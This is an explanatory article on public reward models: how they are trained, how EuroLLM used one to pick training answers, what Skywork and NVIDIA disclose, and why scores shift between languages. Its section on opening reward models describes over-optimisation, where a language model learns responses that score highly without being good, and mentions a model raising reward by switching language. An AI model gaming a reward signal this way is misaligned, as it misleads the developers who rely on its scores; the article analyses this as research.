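# Public reward models for multilingual judgement: their limits and what an open, moderate-sized one would require

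## What a reward model is and where it is used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a judgement of the response's quality, usually as one number. Developers of language models use one when no simple program can check an answer, such as when judging whether an explanation is clear or which of two summaries a reader would prefer. People can make these judgements, but not in the quantities that training requires, so a reward model learns from a limited set of recorded preferences and then scores as much new text as developers need.

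Several developers publish reward models that anyone can download, and other projects build on them. One such project is EuroLLM, in which a mostly European group of universities and companies trains language models for the 24 official languages of the European Union and 11 others. *EuroLLM-22B* (February 2026), the report on the group's largest model, describes how its developers prepared part of the text used to train it to follow instructions. They gathered public datasets of prompts, had several open models write new answers, and kept the answer to each prompt that scored highest under a 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, the AI arm of the Chinese company Kunlun. They then trained their own model to imitate the selected answers. Whether this was a sound way to choose answers depends on how such a reward model is trained and what its score means.

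### From language model to reward model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which represents the text up to that point. An output layer converts the latest hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine which token comes next.

To make a reward model, developers take an existing language model (the base model) and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. Skywork's base model was Google's Gemma 2 27B. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), the model's hidden states have 4,608 numbers and its vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the original output layer returns about 256,000 scores at each step. A typical replacement multiplies each of the 4,608 numbers in the final hidden state by its own weight and adds up the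 products. In *Skywork-Reward* (2024), Liu, Zeng and colleagues gave the new layer random weights, so its output was meaningless before training.

Training supplies the meaning, by way of preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). The rule that connects such labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, every item has a positive strength p, and a judge picks item i over item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, turns the rule into a statement about differences:

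P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any difference to a probability between 0 and 1. Training searches for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

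Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue, and an annotator prefers a correct answer to a muddled one. Partway through training, the reward model scores the correct answer 1.2 and the muddled one 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model assigns a 69% probability to the annotator's choice. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

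Each training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The push on the score difference is proportional to one minus the probability, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so pairs the model ranks wrongly change the weights more than pairs it ranks correctly. Once the scores reach 2.0 and −0.5, the probability is 0.92, the loss is 0.08, and the pair hardly changes the weights. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, and the scale has no natural zero.

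Liu and colleagues trained on about 80,000 preference pairs and went through them twice. They also tried seven other loss functions. None beat the plain Bradley–Terry loss, though four came within half a point of it on RewardBench. This English test measures pairwise accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs in which a reward model scores the chosen response higher.

Skywork's reward model reflects human preferences only loosely, because other models labelled most of its training pairs. According to Liu and colleagues' breakdown, about 17% of the pairs derive from human annotation, GPT-4 labelled another 10%, and an earlier reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the remaining 73%.

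A generative judge instead keeps the language model's output layer. It takes instructions, the prompt and one or more responses as input, and writes out a grade or a choice, sometimes with reasons. *RRC* (2026) calls the two designs discriminative and generative. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) adds an implicit kind, in which the reward comes from a language model trained directly on preferences, with no separate scoring network. EuroLLM's developers also used generative judges. They had the language model Qwen2.5 32B grade answers to a set of synthetic mathematics problems and kept the answers that scored at least 9 out of 10.

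### Which uses need a ranking and which need an absolute score

The EuroLLM procedure is an example of best-of-n selection, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Only the ranking of the responses to each prompt matters, so adding five to all their scores would not change which one is kept. A related method keeps the lowest-scoring response as well as the highest. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, sampled four responses to each of 10,000 prompts, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and trained a language model on these preference pairs.

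Developers first adopted reward models in language modelling for reinforcement learning. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Lambert compares the reward model to the environment in older reinforcement learning, such as a game that awards points, except that here developers have to learn the points system from preferences. The reward model can be much larger than the language model being trained. For Gemma 2, Google used one about ten times as large.

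A ranking is not quite enough for reinforcement learning in its usual form, because the size of the score affects the size of the adjustment. If the algorithm compares each response with the average for its prompt, an offset shared by all the responses does no harm, but one that differs between them does. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) describes one such danger, that a model could learn to raise its reward simply by changing language if the same content scores higher in one language than in another. *RRC* instead builds the rewards from rankings.

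Filtering training data is more demanding, because it usually means comparing answers to different prompts. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem when they assembled their own pairs from Magpie, a collection of synthetic conversations. They kept the top 30% of the mathematics and coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else, ranked by ArmoRM score. But responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model often scored above responses from its 70-billion-parameter relatives. Suspecting a bias in ArmoRM, they subtracted 0.1 from all the scores in one subset and 0.05 from those in another, until the order looked right to them. They did not search for the best offsets. The adjustment worked well enough in practice, but it relied on their prior belief about which models write better, which they could not have got from the scores.

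A safety threshold needs an absolute score, because a response reaches the user only if it scores above a cut-off set by the operator. Zhou and colleagues give an example from a smaller Skywork model with 8 billion parameters. The prompt asks why free speech leads to hate speech; the chosen response challenges the premise and the rejected one accepts it. The model ranks the two correctly in both English and Ukrainian, so pairwise accuracy would count both as successes. But the rejected response scores −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the same filter blocks it in English and lets it through in Ukrainian.

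Evaluating language models with a reward model sometimes takes only a ranking. To find out which of two models is better, one can give both the same prompts and count how often each gets the higher score. But reporting an average score, and comparing that average between languages or test sets, requires a consistent scale.

### What EuroLLM's developers would have to know

EuroLLM's developers used the reward model for best-of-n selection, so the missing zero point did not matter to them, at least when all the candidate answers to a prompt were in the same language. They needed to know whether the top-ranked answer to an Estonian or a Maltese prompt was actually the best one.

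The procedure comes from *Tower+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of translation-focused models. *Tower+* reports that reward models based on Gemma 2 tended to favour answers written by Gemma 2 itself. The team therefore switched to INF-ORM, a reward model built on Llama, for the step in which Gemma models were among the candidates. They kept Skywork's model, which took much less compute to run, for the larger job of choosing instruction data, because no candidate there came from Gemma 2. The answering models that *EuroLLM-22B* lists for the same job come from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Tülu and Llama families, so its developers also avoided the one bias that *Tower+* had reported. They were less careful in another part of the data, where Qwen2.5 32B picked the best answer from a set that included its own.

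Avoiding self-preference does not show that the model can judge Estonian. Google trained Gemma 2 27B on 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text and, according to *Gemma 2*, did not aim for leading multilingual ability. Google then used English-only instruction and preference data. Skywork added preference pairs that, according to its model card, all come from public sources. Hong and colleagues class those sources as English datasets.

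The available tests leave out many European languages. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into other languages to create *M-REWARDBENCH*, and found that every model they tried did worse on it than on the English original. The benchmark omits 13 of the EU's 24 official languages, including Finnish, Hungarian, Irish, Maltese and all three Baltic languages. Zhou and colleagues ran eight evaluators on it, including Skywork's 27B model, and report generally high pairwise accuracy, often above 90%. Those results are reassuring for languages the benchmark covers, such as French and Polish, but applying them to Maltese is an extrapolation.

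There is reasonable evidence that reward models trained in English can work in other languages. Hong and colleagues trained small reward models on English preference pairs and on machine translations of the same pairs, then tested them in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. The English-trained models scored three to four points higher on average. The researchers argue that a multilingual base model already represents many languages well and that English training disturbs those representations least. However, all four test languages have plenty of text online, and the base models were already multilingual. It is hard to say how far the result applies to a low-resource language (one with little text available for training) and a base model trained mainly in English.

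Comparing the new EuroLLM-22B with the previous version cannot isolate what the reward model contributed, because the developers also changed the data sources and the answering models. The new version does better on most multilingual tests, rising from 61.2 to 65.6 on one test of general knowledge in the EU's languages, but it falls from 66.4 to 62.6 on a test of commonsense reasoning. English makes up 60% of the instruction data, and code, mathematics and science another 20%. Only the remaining 20% is in the other languages that the project exists to serve.

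*EuroLLM-22B* calls its judge "Skywork-Gemma2-27B", a name that fits two versions of the model. Skywork released the second after removing 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench's prompts. By the time the report appeared, the model was no longer among the best reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives it an average of 70.5 on seven benchmarks, against 85.8 for a newer Skywork model with 8 billion parameters. These averages don't show whether the newer model would also have chosen better answers in Estonian.

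Others who adopt a public reward model face the same four difficulties as EuroLLM's developers, who were not unusually careless. Reward model developers withhold much of the information needed to judge their models. A reward model's scores and rankings are hard to compare with those of other models, or even with each other. Support for languages other than English is weak and has been tested little. The scores are also biased towards certain styles and values, which a user may not notice until a model trained on those scores has learned the biases.

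## What developers of public reward models release and what they withhold

Skywork published its first reward models in 2024, along with the roughly 80,000 preference pairs used to train them. It trained the eight models of its second generation, Skywork-Reward-V2, on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million, but does not appear to have published those pairs. Both generations are open-weight, so anyone can download and run the models. How much outsiders can learn about them depends on what else the developer releases: the preference pairs, the origin of the labels, the annotators' instructions, the filtering code, the base model and the licences.

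### Weights and preference pairs

Outsiders can test a reward model extensively with its weights alone. Zhou and colleagues needed little else to find that one of Skywork's models gave the same response very different scores in English and Ukrainian. Without the weights, outsiders can usually study only the language models that a reward model helped to train, and its influence on them is hard to separate from that of the rest of their training.

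Testing the weights shows what a model gets wrong but not why. Suppose a reward model ranks Estonian answers badly. Its training set may contain no Estonian, only machine translations, or plenty of good Estonian pairs that the base model was too weak in Estonian to learn from. Each cause needs a different remedy, and they are hard to tell apart without the preference pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that over 95% of the pairs in its second-generation pool are in English and roughly 2.5% in Chinese. That leaves less than 2.5%, or at most about a million pairs, for all other languages. The paper mentions German, French and Spanish as examples but gives no count for any of them.

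Outsiders also need the training pairs to check whether they contain test questions. The 4,957 overlapping pairs in Skywork's first dataset all came from the Magpie Ultra collection. Skywork's model card links to a script by Lambert for finding such overlaps, and the company published the removed pairs separately, so anyone can repeat the check.

For the second generation, Skywork checked for benchmark contamination itself. It dropped every pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. It then searched both prompts and responses for shared runs as short as five words and used a language model to filter out false matches. This search found no contamination. The procedure was careful, but readers cannot verify the result.

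The same is true of personal information. A language model scanned the pool and flagged about 28,000 pairs (0.07%), rating 1,478 of them highly sensitive. Skywork concluded that most of the sensitive cases contained only indirect identifiers, such as ages and birthdates. Under EU data protection law, details that identify someone indirectly can still be personal data, so a European public body might want to see those pairs before relying on the model.

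Skywork at least describes its pool of preference data in some detail. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also discusses InternLM2-Reward, a series of open-weight models trained on 2.4 million closed-source preference pairs, mainly in English and Chinese.

### Whether Skywork has published its 40 million pairs

Skywork calls the pool SynPref-40M, and secondary sites disagree about whether it is public. Skywork's launch announcement (Skywork, 2025) links to the models, the code repository and the paper, but not to the data. The repository's README for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, in a copy from April 2026, lists the eight models and explains how to run them, but offers no preference pairs. A summary of *Skywork-Reward-V2* on the site Paper Notes lists the dataset as publicly available, but neither Skywork page supports this.

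On the page for *Skywork-Reward-V2* at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, one reader asked whether Skywork would open-source the dataset and another asked for the data or the pipeline code. Neither had received a reply there by 1 May 2026.

The confusion may come from the paper itself, which states that the licences of the source datasets permit redistribution and that Skywork maintains licence, attribution and usage files for the collection. A developer would prepare these before releasing the collection, but they do not make it public.

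Skywork might have published the pairs since May. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), from November, still trained its generative judges on the old 80,000-pair set, together with other public data. This is only weak evidence that nothing better was available, since a small set takes less compute to train on.

### Labels, instructions and filtering code

Unless a developer discloses who or what labelled the pairs, outsiders cannot tell whose judgement the reward model has learned. Descriptions of a dataset can also become inaccurate as others reuse it. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* describes the sources of the 80,000-pair set as curated by rule-based filtering and human verification, and therefore reliable, but Liu and colleagues' breakdown shows that other models labelled most of the pairs. Readers can discover this because Skywork published both the pairs and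 their sources.

In Skywork's test, language models working without human guidance fell further behind people on subjective pairs than on objective ones. The models relabelled pairs that Skywork's annotators had already verified, and agreed with the annotators on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. People working without AI tools agreed on 81% and 76%, respectively.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* names the language models that helped to label its data, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, but does not report how many labels each supplied. It is also vague about the human share. It reports fewer than 500,000 fully human-verified pairs, but also that fewer than 20 annotators, some of them authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 annotations, well below the stated ceiling. Readers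 would need the dataset to count the verified pairs themselves.

NVIDIA is more open about the labels for some of its reward models. The model card for Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Principle (NVIDIA, 2025) lists HelpSteer3, a public dataset with human labels, as the training data. The dataset contains 77,564 responses, each with up to three written assessments of 50 to 250 words. A user who disagrees with the reward model can look up similar cases and read what the annotators objected to.

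Annotator instructions also show whether a questionable preference is a mistake or what the developer asked for. If a reward model favours long answers, for example, the annotators may have followed instructions to reward completeness. *HelpSteer* (2023), the paper on an earlier NVIDIA dataset, includes its guidelines in an appendix and defines every attribute and rating level. It also reports that about 200 annotators in the United States did the work, which is useful to know before applying their judgements to answers in Polish.

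For Skywork's second-generation reward models, a language model wrote a guideline for each pair of responses, and annotators judged the pair against it instead of stating their own preference. The paper acknowledges that this may fail to capture minority preferences. It summarises the protocol and refers readers to supplementary materials for the full prompts given to the language models. Human curation raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points without the annotation instructions and by 3.2 points with the full protocol, which also gave annotators search engines and AI assistants.

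The filtering code determines which pairs reach the reward model. Skywork described one filter on the model card for its first generation. It trained a reward model on its other sources, used that model to score the pairs in a safety dataset called WildGuard, and kept only the pairs whose scores matched the existing label. A filter like this removes mislabelled pairs, but it also removes correctly labelled pairs that the model scores wrongly, and these may be the most useful for training. Because both WildGuard and the filtered set are public, an outsider can compare them to see what Skywork removed.

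Nobody outside Skywork can do this for the second generation, where the discarded pairs number about 14 million. Skywork also trained an experimental model on the whole pool, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped in about a third of the pairs, and it scored even better on benchmarks. But Skywork lacked the money to verify the swapped labels thoroughly and recommends the model only for research. The paper suggests studying why the pipeline removes the pairs it does, which would require the discarded pairs and preferably the code.

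*When Data is the Algorithm* shows that outsiders can improve preference data when it is public. It used a reward model to check whether each chosen response in five open preference datasets looked better than the rejected one, then removed noisy and redundant pairs and combined the rest. The mixture was 30% smaller than the best of the five datasets and gave better results on key benchmarks.

All the reward models in the table below have downloadable weights. The last is a generative judge that NVIDIA (2026) released in June and used to train its largest language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra.

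| Reward model | Preference pairs | Origin of the labels | Terms on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, first generation (8B and 27B, 2024) | About 80,000, published | Mostly other models; about 17% derive from human annotation | Skywork Community License |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (0.6B to 8B, 2025) | 26 million from a pool of 40 million; no download on Skywork's pages as of spring 2026 | Over 40 public datasets, rechecked by people and language models | Apache 2.0 for versions built on Qwen3; Llama licences for the others |
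| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Principle (NVIDIA, 2025) | HelpSteer3, published | People | NVIDIA Open Model License and Llama 3.3 licence |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra GenRM (NVIDIA, 550B, 2026) | Earlier version published; release of the updated version planned | A mix of human and automated labels across all the training data | OpenMDW-1.1 |

### Base models and how licences stack

All these developers name their base model, which helps users judge how much weight to give agreement between reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. When two such models agree on an answer, the second adds little evidence, but a user who did not know they were related might take the agreement as confirmation.

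A reward model is also subject to its base model's licence. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, a 2024 model card, lists all the training data as CC BY 4.0, which permits any use with attribution. But the model is a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1, so its users still have to accept Meta's terms.

Meta's Llama 3.1 licence allows most commercial use, but with conditions that ordinary open-source licences don't have. Users must follow an acceptable use policy, and companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need separate permission. Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to improve another AI model, and then distributes that model, must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Under a strict reading, the naming rule could apply to a language model whose developers chose its training data with a Llama-based reward model, since the scores are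 outputs too. It is unclear whether Meta would enforce the rule in that case.

Developers can add their own terms, so reward models built on closely related base models can carry different licences. Alibaba released its language model Qwen3-32B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. NVIDIA built a 32-billion-parameter generative judge on it but released the judge under the NVIDIA Open Model License. Skywork kept Apache 2.0 for its own Qwen3-based reward models.

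*HelpSteer3-Preference* describes more than 40,000 human-annotated preference pairs, which are easy to reuse because they are released under CC BY 4.0. A dataset that combines many sources is harder to reuse because each source keeps its own terms. Lawyers also disagree about when a dataset's terms carry over to a model trained on it.

The hardest terms to trace are those of the models that wrote the responses or the labels. Skywork's first dataset includes two Magpie collections generated by the original Llama 3, whose licence forbade using its outputs to improve any language model outside the Llama 3 family. With Llama 3.1, Meta dropped that ban and extended its existing naming rule to models trained on Llama's outputs. Skywork used OpenAI's models as labellers for the second generation, and OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models. It is debatable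 whether a reward model competes with ChatGPT, and such terms generally bind the customer who accepted them rather than everyone who later downloads the result. But a legally cautious organisation would still want to know which labels are affected, and only the developer can provide that information.

A company can probably run any of the four reward models in the table internally, once it has checked the conditions. Modifying one and publishing the result is harder. For example, a university whose funder requires an open-source licence could not release a Llama-based reward model under Apache 2.0, even if its own data were permissively licensed. It could release a modified version of one of Skywork's Qwen3-based models under that licence, but it could not give the funder the data Skywork used to train the original. It would be safer to train a new reward model on HelpSteer3-Preference, starting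 from a base model under Apache 2.0.

NVIDIA's licence terms have become simpler as it has moved away from Llama. *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026) describes a judge NVIDIA released in March, which builds on Qwen3 and comes under Apache 2.0. The June model builds on NVIDIA's own Nemotron 3 Ultra and comes under OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models. But the models have also grown. The 70-billion-parameter model from 2025 needs at least two 80 GB accelerators, while the June model needs at least 16 of these or eight larger ones. For a small public institute, the hardware would now be a bigger obstacle than the licence.

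The June model is also less open than one might assume from its licence. NVIDIA says the training data includes private datasets, and the card lists the models that generated many of them as undisclosed or unknown. The preference data is an updated version of a set NVIDIA had already released, but when the card appeared, NVIDIA still only planned to release the update. An outsider could get a good idea of the new version from the old one, but could not reproduce the model.

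### How openness can be graded

Releases vary in so many ways that a single label such as "open" is not very informative. The European Open Source AI Index (OSAI Index) instead assesses AI systems on 14 criteria. Five concern the availability of the base model's data and weights, the final model's data and weights, and the training code. Six concern documentation, including a model card, a peer-reviewed paper and a datasheet for the data. The other three cover packaging, API access and licences.

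For example, as of September 2025, the entry for Apertus, a family of multilingual language models from Swiss public institutions, recorded published data for both the base and final models, weights from many stages of training, several code repositories and an Apache 2.0 licence. It also recorded that there was no preprint or peer-reviewed paper. The entry therefore showed that Apertus was strong on availability but had gaps in its documentation.

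None of the 14 criteria is specific to reward models. The index is designed for systems that people use directly, and it distinguishes the base model from the model "that the end user interacts with". Most of the criteria could still apply to a reward model. Skywork-Reward-V2 would do well on weights, paper and model card, and badly on data and training code. But no criterion directly covers who labelled the preference pairs or what instructions the labellers followed. A thorough datasheet could include both, though a developer could also get credit for a datasheet that mentions them only briefly.

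The licence criterion also fits awkwardly. A project meets it if licences approved by the Open Source Initiative cover the whole project, including the data. The Initiative approves software licences, and CC BY 4.0 is not one of them. Taken literally, the criterion would count against a reward model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, although that dataset's CC BY 4.0 terms are among the most permissive available.

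A more serious gap is that the index can miss the reward models used to build the systems it grades. A developer might use a reward model to choose training answers by best-of-n selection, then publish all the prompts and selected answers. The system could then score well on data even if nobody can inspect the reward model's own training data. Users of the finished model would be unable to trace the preferences that shaped it.

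### The argument over opening reward models

Lambert raised this problem in the newsletter Interconnects in 2023, when the leading companies gave outsiders no substantive access to their reward models. The article, *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, mainly argues that a reward model filters what a language model has learned before users see it. If a chatbot gives inconsistent moral advice, its reward model is probably inconsistent too, and researchers should be able to test it directly.

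The article also points out that an undisclosed reward model makes test results hard to interpret, because a company could use best-of-n selection on each test question and report the score as if it came from the language model alone. Lambert asked only for researchers to have API access, which is much less than publishing the weights. Even this would let outsiders measure a reward model's preferences, though not find out where they came from.

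Supporters of full release argue that a free reward model lowers the cost of training a well-behaved language model, so fewer developers would have an excuse to skip that step. Experts in many fields could also correct the model's judgements, on a scale no company could afford. Supporters say that if reward models are going to shape what widely used systems say, the public should be able to see and dispute the values in them. They also think release carries little risk, because a language model gets most of its abilities from its initial training on large amounts of text and the reward model adds few.

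The main objection to releasing a reward model is that it becomes easier to game. Every reward model has flaws, and a language model trained against one for long enough will learn to produce responses that score highly without being good, a problem called over-optimisation. If careless developers over-optimised against a public reward model, the bad results could discredit the approach. Writers could also tailor misleading text to a public reward model, much as website owners tailor pages to a search engine. Some critics would therefore prefer companies to release the finished language model and keep the reward model private.

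There are good replies to parts of this. A developer can over-optimise by training too long against a private reward model just as easily as against a public one, and when the model is public, outsiders can find its flaws and warn others. A finished language model is a poor substitute for a public reward model because it does not let anyone examine the standard its developers trained it to meet.

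The comparison with search engines has much more force when the score decides whose text gets published or which company's model tops a ranking than when a developer uses a reward model to choose among answers that it generated itself. EuroLLM's developers used one in this second way, and nobody in that process is trying to cheat. One proposed solution is to publish one reward model for training and keep another hidden for testing, but this could work only if the hidden model has different weaknesses. Many leading reward models share a base model or training data, so a developer would have to build the second one separately rather than pick another from the top of a leaderboard.

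The risk of gaming also comes mainly from releasing the weights. Anyone who has downloaded a reward model can search for text that it overrates by scoring millions of candidates. The preference pairs and annotator instructions might speed up that search a little, but they would help far more with diagnosing and correcting the flaws. Fear of gaming may be a reason to keep a whole reward model private, but it is a weak reason to publish the weights and withhold the data, as happened with InternLM2-Reward and Skywork-Reward-V2.

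## Why reward scores cannot be compared across prompts, languages and models

If a reward model scores one answer to a prompt 3 and another 2, it rates the first more highly. Ordinary training does not guarantee that a 3 also indicates a better answer than a 2 given for a different prompt, or for the same prompt in Ukrainian. NVIDIA warns on the model card for its Llama-based 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores should be compared only between responses to the same prompt.

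### What the loss leaves open

Because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences, adding any number c(x) to the scores of both responses to a prompt x leaves it unchanged:

[r(x, chosen) + c(x)] − [r(x, rejected) + c(x)] = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

Because c can differ from prompt to prompt, training fixes the differences between scores for the same prompt but does not set a common zero across prompts. If c were the same for every prompt, it would shift all scores equally and they could still be compared.

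The language of a prompt is part of the prompt, so c can also differ between languages. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to an English prompt, giving 2 to the better one and −1 to the worse. When the prompt and answers are translated exactly into Ukrainian, it gives them 7 and 4. The difference is 3 in both languages, and σ(3) is about 0.95, so the model assigns a probability of about 95% to the correct choice in each, with a loss of about 0.05. But an operator who accepts answers scoring above 3 would accept both Ukrainian answers and neither English one. More training on the same pairs would not reliably bring the scales together, because shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount does not change the loss.

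In practice c(x) is not random. A reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so some of what it learns about good answers to one prompt carries over to others. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studied how much carries over in six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested in English. On HelpSteer2, a set of answers with human ratings, the models scored the answers to some prompts higher overall than the answers to others. These differences between prompts accounted for between 34% and 64% of the variation in the models' scores, but roughly none of the variation in the human ratings.

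Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also set a threshold for each model that kept 30% of the answers in one half of an older dataset, HelpSteer. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the answers in the other half, which many users could accept, but 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Some of that increase may reflect better answers, since the two datasets drew their answers from different sources, but a user could not tell this from the scores alone.

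Each reward model has its own c(x), which causes problems when several models are combined. Suppose three models agree about which of two answers is better, but for this prompt one model's scores run 10 points above the second's and the third's run 10 points below. The median is then always the second model's score and the minimum is always the third's, so combining them achieves nothing. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that medians and minimums become meaningless. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a similar danger for a reward model with several output layers, whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. If the layers drift apart by arbitrary constants, some of the measured disagreement comes from those constants rather than from uncertainty.

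Differences between scores are easier to compare than the scores themselves. The Bradley–Terry loss ties a difference of 3 to a 95% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred, so in principle that difference means the same in every Bradley–Terry model. In practice this holds only if each model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 95% of the time when it assigns a probability of 95%. Other designs use different scales. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model that derives its scores from probabilities. When its developers kept only the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2, about half of them, its accuracy was 87%. In a Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of only 55%.

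### Higher scores for lower-resource languages

The English and Ukrainian scores above are invented, but Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They used RewardBench and its translations in M-REWARDBENCH, so the content was the same in all 23 languages. For each language, they took 100 items from each of four categories (chat, hard chat, reasoning and safety) and had each model score the rejected response. They tested four reward models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, two of them from Skywork, and four generative judges with 14 to 72 billion. The judges received instructions in the item's language and graded responses from 1 to 5.

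All eight showed a language-dependent score shift, meaning that they gave the same content systematically different scores in different languages. The judges' average grade was 3.71 in Hindi and 3.20 in Italian. After the researchers put the reward models' scores on a common scale, Greek scored highest and English lowest. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web. A language's average score and its share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, had a Spearman correlation of −0.81 (this measure compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1). The correlation was weaker for the judges.

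Indonesian and Chinese were exceptions, coming just above English at the bottom of the reward models' ranking despite having far fewer pages. "Low-resource" is also relative here, because the benchmark classifies all 23 languages as high- or medium-resource. The study therefore covers nothing comparable to Maltese or Irish. The trend suggests even higher scores for such languages, but that is an extrapolation.

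To see how the shift would affect a filter, Zhou and colleagues set a threshold for each model and category at the median score and counted how many responses passed in each language. The gap was widest on hard chat, where acceptance rates for the most and least favoured languages were 43 points apart. This appears to be an average over the four reward models, since one of them, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1, had a wider gap on safety, accepting 23% of responses in English and 67% in Ukrainian. Its pairwise accuracy in those languages was 93% and 87%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have had little reason to suspect the gap. Even among languages with pairwise accuracy above 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points.

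Because only the rejected responses were scored, another interpretation is possible. A reward model that understands Ukrainian less well may miss what is wrong with a bad answer and score it too high, but also miss what is right with a good one and score it too low. The Ukrainian scale would then be compressed rather than shifted upwards. Scores were most spread out in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence without the good answers. The distinction matters little to someone running a safety filter, who mostly cares about bad answers, but it matters more to someone who wants to correct the scores by subtracting a constant, since that would correct a shift but not compression.

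Zhou and colleagues then tested two more judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, the latter with step-by-step reasoning turned on. They call both frontier models, but both date from 2025 and are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

| Judge | Category | Difference between highest and lowest average grade (1–5 scale) | Gap in acceptance rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Safety | 0.63 | 19.6 |
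| GPT-4.1-mini | Hard chat | 0.55 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety | 1.28 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Hard chat | 0.71 | 29.7 |

Reasoning evidently did not remove the shift, and neither did an explicit grading scale, even though such a scale might have been expected to supply the common zero that the Bradley–Terry loss lacks.

Other studies also find that generative judges are inconsistent across languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports that when Fu and Liu had judges grade parallel texts in 25 languages, agreement between languages averaged about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower for low-resource languages, and larger judges did no better. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) found that switching the language reversed 10% to 14% of judges' choices between two answers. Adding a constant to both answers' scores could not reverse a choice,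 so generative judges must have another problem besides a shifted scale.

All of Zhou and colleagues' items had the prompt and response in the same language. A language model in reinforcement learning can change only the language of its response, so their results do not show that it would gain by switching. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, where they left each prompt unchanged and translated the response into ten languages. They report that a mismatch between the prompt's language and the response's lowers the score, which would usually make switching a bad strategy.

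The penalty varied between models. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen3 was most consistent when the prompt was in Chinese, while two reward models built on Llama and Gemma favoured English. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the difference reflects the languages in each base model's training text, but did not test this. Ordinary training can in principle correct this bias, because c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt and so does not affect the differences between them. The training data would need preference pairs whose two responses are in different languages, but Zhang and colleagues note that prompts and responses in such data typically share a language.

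### How far uncertainty explains the shift

Zhou and colleagues propose that a model judges text in a language more loosely when it is unsure what good text in that language looks like. This could raise scores in lower-resource languages, even though language models generally perform worse in them.

They measured uncertainty by adding up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the base model assigned to each token in a response. Since the translations share their content, a higher total indicates a harder language rather than a harder answer. For one Llama-based model, the average total was 3,603 in English and 9,441 in Hebrew. Averaging per token would have hidden this difference, because the model splits Hebrew into more tokens, which nearly cancels out the higher total.

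Languages with more surprise received higher scores. The correlation was 0.81 after averaging over all reward models and categories, but only 0.35 to 0.67 for individual models, so averaging makes the link look stronger than it is. Measures that do not use token probabilities, such as disagreement among one judge's repeated judgements, also rose with the scores.

Knowing the language helped to predict a score even when the surprise was already known in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and category, so uncertainty is not the whole explanation. In an extreme case, the Llama-based Skywork model on hard chat, surprise alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores and language alone explained 16.5%.

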